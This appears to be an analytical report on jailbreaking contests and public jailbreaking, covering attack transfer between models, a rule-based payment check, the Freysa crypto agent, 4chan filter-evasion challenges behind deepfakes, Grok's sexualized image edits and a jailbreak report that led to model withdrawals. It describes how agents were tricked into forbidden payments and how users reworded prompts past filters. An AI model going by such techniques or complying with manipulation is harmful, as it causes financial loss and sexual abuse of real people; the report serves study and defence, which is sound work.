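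Individual players may have improved even though the line is straight, because it combines many people's attacks on many targets. Suppose that beginners succeed 3% of the time on the first week's targets. In the second week, everyone moves on to harder targets, where a beginner would succeed only 1% of the time. If practice has tripled each player's chance of success on a given target, the overall success rate will still be 3% and the line will stay straight.

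Turnover can have the same effect. If experienced players improve while weaker newcomers join, the two changes may cancel out. Both processes are plausible, because the organisers released new scenarios in waves and entrants could switch targets at any time.

The lines also weren't perfectly straight. Breaks of Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models rose faster for a while, somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think people may have found a good strategy then and reused it. For two more models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, they link the sharp rises to the discovery of templates that worked widely. All these rises could come from one person's discovery being repeated many times, even though they look like learning.

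To measure individual learning, a researcher would need to track each player across attempts, adjust for the difficulty of the target, and separate new attacks from variations on old ones. A player who has found a good template will show a sudden jump in success even if their general ability hasn't changed.

### Whether a winning attack works elsewhere

The contests appear to differ in how well attacks transferred between models. Zou and colleagues found that successful attacks from the 2025 contest often worked on other models. One template, with little changed except the harmful request, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. In APort Vault, by contrast, no attack at Levels 2 to 4 produced a forbidden payment on more than five of the 14 models.

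This is partly because the researchers started with different attacks. Zou and colleagues kept only attacks that had already succeeded, checked them with a stricter judge, and took up to five for each pairing of model and scenario. Uchibeke replayed nearly everything people had typed at Levels 2 to 4, which came to 2,809 attacks, most of which never worked. When the replay included the whole conversation, 73 of them beat at least one model.

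Looking only at those 73 attacks is fairer, but transfer is still low. They worked on an average of 1.8 models each. Each attack needed one success to make the list, and if we exclude that success, the attacks worked in only about 6% of the remaining cases. Selection therefore can't fully explain the low transfer.

The two studies also counted different things. Zou and colleagues report that after ten attacks per scenario, most models had broken the rules in nearly every scenario, but only one of the ten attacks had to work. Uchibeke ran each attack once per model in each form and counted how many models it worked on, which is a much harder standard.

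APort's data show that the definition of success matters even more. At Level 4 the agent was allowed to pay one approved recipient, and 809 of the 1,293 attacks got all 14 models to make a payment. If any payment counted as a success, nearly two thirds of the attacks would have transferred to every model. But all of those payments went to the approved recipient, and only 25 of 34,972 runs at that level sent money to anyone else.

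Uchibeke warns that a payment is not necessarily harmless just because the recipient was on the list, since someone may still have tricked the agent into making it. The strict definition could therefore miss some manipulation.

Whether an attack works on other models also depends heavily on the model it was found on. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the indirect injection contest and ran them on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other contest models. The attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Attacks that beat a resistant model are usually strong enough to beat weaker ones, but an attack on a weak model may succeed because the model is easy to break.

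APort's attackers faced one live payment agent and could not adapt their messages to the 14 models in the replay. An attack that worked on one of those models might have succeeded by luck. Even in the indirect injection contest, a successful attack often failed when the researchers ran it again on the same model, so some of the apparent failure to transfer is randomness.

The results suggest that an attack proven against a resistant model will work on many weaker ones, but that copying a typical contest entry will achieve very little. Uchibeke writes that a company could probably escape a known attack by switching models, though it would gain no general protection. That advice fits the APort attacks, but relying on it would be risky against an attack that had already succeeded against Opus.

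Attackers can reuse the techniques behind successful attacks even when the exact texts don't transfer. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 summarise the techniques behind successful attacks from LLMail-Inject's second phase and then write 500 new ones. Without further adjustment, 90 of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2. Other attackers could use such a summary to draw on the contestants' skill, though they would usually still need many attempts to succeed against GPT-5.2.

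### A permission check outside the model

APort Vault also tested a safeguard in which a separate program checks each transfer the agent requests. The program compares the recipient, the amount and any required codes with a written policy, and blocks the transfer if anything doesn't match. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so an attacker can't talk it into making an exception.

Uchibeke replayed the same attacks with and without this check. At Levels 2 to 4, the agents made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs without it and none in 69,297 runs with it. In the 68,970 cases that finished under both conditions, they made 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it.

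The check achieved this while allowing nearly all payments. The agents requested payments about equally often in both conditions, and 25,370 runs with the check included a completed payment. The program blocked 187 of the 25,640 transfers it examined, 148 of them because of the recipient.

Uchibeke designed and ran the test himself, and he founded APort Technologies, which develops the check, so he has an obvious interest in the result. He also released the data and the scoring code. The zero is easy to believe because the check compares each recipient with the same list that defines a forbidden payment. As long as the software works and the agent can't get around it, the result has to be zero. The experiment therefore confirms that the check worked, but it doesn't measure how well the check would withstand people trying to defeat it.

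Because the attacks were replayed, the attackers couldn't respond to a blocked payment by trying something else. A real attacker might change the approved list, take over an approved recipient's account, or find a route to the money that skips the check. Many runs came from the same sessions, so Uchibeke calculates the uncertainty by session. His upper limit is a failure in 0.38% of sessions, and it applies only to attacks like the ones replayed.

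The live contest was a somewhat better test of determined attackers. No one won the $5,000 prize for Level 5, where the policy allowed no payments, despite hundreds of attempts. But an agent that can never make payments is of little use to a bank, and it is harder to block bad payments without blocking good ones. Every request in the replay came from an attack, so the study couldn't measure how often the check would stop an ordinary customer.

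The same trade-off is more direct for filters that read text. In LLMail-Inject's second phase, no team beat GPT-4o mini when all the defences were on together. But in a test by Abdelnabi and colleagues, the contest's combined filters flagged 10% of 1,000 real office emails as attacks.

A permission check works best when someone can write down in advance which actions are allowed. It could have stopped many of the forbidden actions in the agent contests, such as opening another patient's records. It is much less useful against a jailbreak that asks for dangerous information, because the harm is in the answer and there is no recipient or amount to check.

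## Games played on live systems and the harm that followed

Everyone in the prize competitions had agreed to take part. The organisers built the targets for people to break, and the patient records and bank accounts were made up. People also make a game of breaking systems that are open to the public, sometimes at the owner's invitation. When players choose the target themselves, they can harm people who have never heard of the game, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger gives to an image generator.

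### Freysa: the losers paid for the prize

In November 2024 the developers of an AI agent named Freysa gave it control of a pot of cryptocurrency, instructed it never to hand the money over, and charged people to try to talk it into doing so. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players sent 482 messages before one of them won $47,316.

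The first message cost $10, and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500. By the end, the fee had reached about $449. Under this rule, players would have spent roughly $53,000 in total, half of it on the last 86 messages. The 70% of fees that went into the pot would have supplied about $37,000 of the prize. The rest may have come from an opening stake or from a rise in the price of ether, which players paid in.

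Players had more to study than most jailbreakers do. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, notes that anyone could inspect the agent's system prompt and source code, so players could read the instructions they had to get around and see which function would release the money. They could apparently also read one another's messages, since Willison retrieved what he thought was the winning conversation from the site, and The Block quoted failed attempts. One player posed as a security auditor, and others tried philosophical and emotional appeals. Someone who joined late could rule these out, but paid up to 45 times as much per message as the first player.

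The winning message misdescribed what the payout function was for, and the model then used the function. Someone who didn't know how the agent worked would probably not have thought of this, so the text itself is some evidence of skill.

This player's win is much weaker evidence. The game ended at the first success, so it would have produced one winner whether the players were experts or guessing at random. If every message had the same chance of success, a first win on the 482nd message gives a 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 0.005% to 0.8%.

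Some of the 482 messages may not have been serious attempts. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, if time ran out with no winner, the last person to send a message would generally get the largest share of the pot. This gave people a reason to send a message even if they had no idea how to win.

The developers soon ran a second game, and a player won its $12,920 prize in a similar way. The developers evidently hadn't fixed the weakness. The second win is weak evidence of the first winner's ability, because by then anybody could have copied the idea. For a third game, which paid out $20,843, the developers hid the system prompt at first and revealed it over seven days.

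The developers risked little of their own money because the players financed most of the prize. Players spent about $270 each on average, though a few late messages made up much of the total. According to email interview answers that the developers relayed in Freysa's name, half of the remaining 30% of the fees was returned to players and the other half was for funding later games. The developers also cut the maximum fee to $20 for the second game because the cost of the first had scared many people off. Everyone who lost money had chosen to pay under published rules, so their losses resemble those of lottery players.

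### Daily challenges on 4chan

People were already playing uninvited games on live systems a year earlier. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes how users of the message board 4chan made antisemitic pictures with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator in October 2023. The tool refused prompts that contained certain words, and a second filter checked the image, but Bellingcat found both easy to get around. Users exchanged advice on rewording prompts, and a guide that spread across several sites recommended making the pictures funny and provocative. In the first days of October, 254 posts on one 4chan board mentioned the tool's web address.

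By January 2024, people were competing daily to get past image generators' filters. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift to a challenge on a 4chan thread to make lewd pictures of famous women with commercial image generators. The competitions had been running for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. In the thread's instructions, participants were asked to share new ways past the filters and wished good luck, according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024).

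The documented reward was status. Users complimented good images and asked for the prompts behind them, and there is no sign of points or money. Copying prompts probably worked better here than it does for text, because users could see straight away whether an image prompt had worked. Each success also caused harm, because users could only earn this status by making another fake image of a real woman.

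The first explicit image of Swift appeared in the thread on January 6. Such images reached Telegram on January 17 and X on January 18. One post on X drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in the roughly 17 hours before it came down, according to The Verge, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days.

The same 4chan community targeted other public figures more often than Swift, Graphika analyst Cristina López G. said in a statement accompanying the company's report, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. Few of those figures had a fan base like Swift's to drown out the fakes.

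The tool that made the pictures of Swift is less certain. OpenAI said its tools had not made them. Microsoft said it was still investigating and had strengthened its safeguards.

Stricter commercial filters seem to have changed how people on these boards work without stopping them. López G., in *Abusing Athletes*, found 4chan users sharing sexual fakes of five skaters and skiers during the 2026 Winter Olympics. Some users asked for pictures, and more technically skilled ones made them. The skilled users had moved to running image models on their own computers, with small add-on files that help a model reproduce one person's appearance. Because this setup has no company filter to get past, using it is strictly speaking no longer jailbreaking, though the athletes are harmed all the same. Anyone who downloads one of the add-on files can keep making new pictures of that person.

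### Grok on X

Getting similar pictures out of Grok, the chatbot built into X, took much less ingenuity. In December 2025 its developer, xAI, added image editing. A user could reply to someone's photograph, publicly ask Grok to change it, and get the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that people who wanted such images previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the image in private and then post it elsewhere.

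Several groups tried to measure what followed. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used AI to help analyse a sample of 20,000 images and estimated a total of about 3 million sexualized images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It also estimated that there were 23,000 such images of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The research group AI Forensics did a separate count of images showing people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reported.

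| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| The New York Times | Nine days from late December | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | Sexualized images of adults or children | 65% of 20,000 sampled images |
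| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Requests for intimate images of a real person that Grok carried out | About 3% of 50,041 image conversations |

The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. X restricted the feature on January 14, though Engadget reported that the separate Grok app would still undress people in photographs.

Fontana and colleagues started collecting data five weeks later. They used a far narrower definition, so their much lower figure doesn't measure how well the restriction worked. A model flagged 2,643 conversations, and one researcher checked each by hand and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of these, the user wrote as if they were the person in the picture, so some may have involved consent. But cases appeared throughout the period, so X had not stopped the abuse.

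Users sent Grok a great many requests, but this probably wasn't a game in the way the 4chan challenge was, since nobody has documented rules, scores or a prize. Much of it wasn't jailbreaking either, because a plain request was often enough. More than half of the confirmed conversations involved a change to a sexualized outfit, 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, and three quarters combined at least two kinds of edit. Some people did use substitute terms to get past Grok's safeguards, according to an audit of 43 incidents cited by Fontana and colleagues.

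Users may have copied one another, because anyone who saw a successful request could repeat it on a different photograph, but there is better evidence that some users persisted. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active made a fifth of the requests, an average of about 34 each. 669 users appear only once, but the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, so some of those users had probably made other requests.

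About 81% of the people in the pictures appeared to be women. Fontana and colleagues used a model to classify the targets, and it labelled 23% of them private individuals. That share is very rough, because the model's labels for people's public roles matched human judgments only 52% of the time.

All of these counts measure the number of images, not the harm to the people in them. The best evidence of that harm comes from research on image-based sexual abuse in general. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people, which found that the harm went beyond immediate distress to isolation and ruptured social lives. Similar effects are likely here, but nobody knows how many of the people targeted using Grok suffered them.

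Getting an image removed may also be difficult. In an earlier audit of X, which Fontana and colleagues cite, the platform removed nothing within three weeks of reports of nonconsensual sexual content, but it quickly removed content after copyright complaints.

### A reported jailbreak takes two models offline

Amazon's report on its researchers' tests of Claude Fable 5 shows how one jailbreak can harm people who had nothing to do with it, although the tests were not a game. Anthropic says the report contributed to the government order of June 12, 2026, which led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, but the company understood it to be about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said the order came after the government learned of the Amazon report.

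Officials have been less direct. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" in a post when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The jailbreak report seems to have contributed to the order, but it's unclear how much.

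The harm to users is much clearer. The order restricted access by foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out for almost three weeks. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed a letter objecting that the order took useful tools away from defenders.

Some of the harm continued after the models came back. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed the report, had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been right that defenders would be worse off, although the filter does seem to have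 fixed the bypass, at least for that specific technique.

Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. It adopted this policy before the order and says the policy has real drawbacks with customers.

### Does playing in public expose faults early?

People who defend public jailbreaking argue that somebody will find the faults anyway, so it's better for everyone to learn of them early. The Grok case partly supports this argument. Because the requests and pictures were public, outsiders measured the problem within weeks, and X restricted the feature two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. A private report might have achieved less. A few months earlier, Barton-Cooper had written to xAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

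A tester needs to find a fault only once. A few edited photographs of consenting adults would have shown what edits Grok allowed, and the next three million images added very little to that knowledge. Journalists could also have described the fault and put the same pressure on X without anyone undressing strangers in photographs.

Early exposure also helps little unless the owner acts on it. Bellingcat had reported weak filters on Bing Image Creator three months before the Swift images spread, and Microsoft strengthened its safeguards again afterwards. Bellingcat focused mostly on hateful pictures, so Microsoft may have fixed those problems and missed others. Freysa's second game was won with much the same trick as its first, even though the developers had the first winning message.

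The 4chan players treated jailbreaking as a game and weren't trying to get anything fixed. López G. said in a statement quoted by The New York Times that the players saw new restrictions as just another obstacle to defeat.

The defence is much more convincing when the system's owner has agreed, the secrets are dummies and no outsider's picture or money is at stake. The prize competitions met these conditions, and Freysa came close. Such games can still teach people techniques that work on other systems, as the transfer results from the competitions show. But the 4chan and Grok images harmed outsiders directly, while no harm to an outsider from Freysa's winning message has been documented.

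### What incident records count

Public records of AI incidents don't reliably separate invited attacks from abuse. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists Freysa as involving harm to property, a classification written by AI software. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* calls the payout "unauthorized", although the developers had offered the money to anyone who could obtain it.

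The same monitor's entry on the 4chan challenge, OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Taylor Swift Originate from 4Chan Challenge* (2024), also has AI-written labels. Counting entries alone would give a voluntary contest the same weight as a campaign of sexual abuse.

Another catalogue, the AI Incident Database, lists the 4chan story under an incident named after Swift. Graphika found that the board's users targeted other women more often, but the title doesn't mention them. Such databases draw on news coverage, which private individuals are even less likely to attract.

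Fontana and colleagues also had to leave out 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available, perhaps because users or X had taken them down. Abusive images may be more likely than others to disappear, but even if all 1,436 had been abusive, the share would have risen only from 3% to just under 6%. The larger gap is that the study covers only public conversations on X. It can't include pictures that people made in the separate Grok app, and pictures made with a model on someone's own computer leave no public trace unless the person posts them.

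The reports also don't include enough information to explain why some users succeeded. Graphika found that people on 4chan shared tips and asked for each other's prompts, but it didn't report how many people took part or how many attempts failed. A user who got past a filter may have been unusually skilled, tried many wordings, or pasted a prompt someone else had posted.
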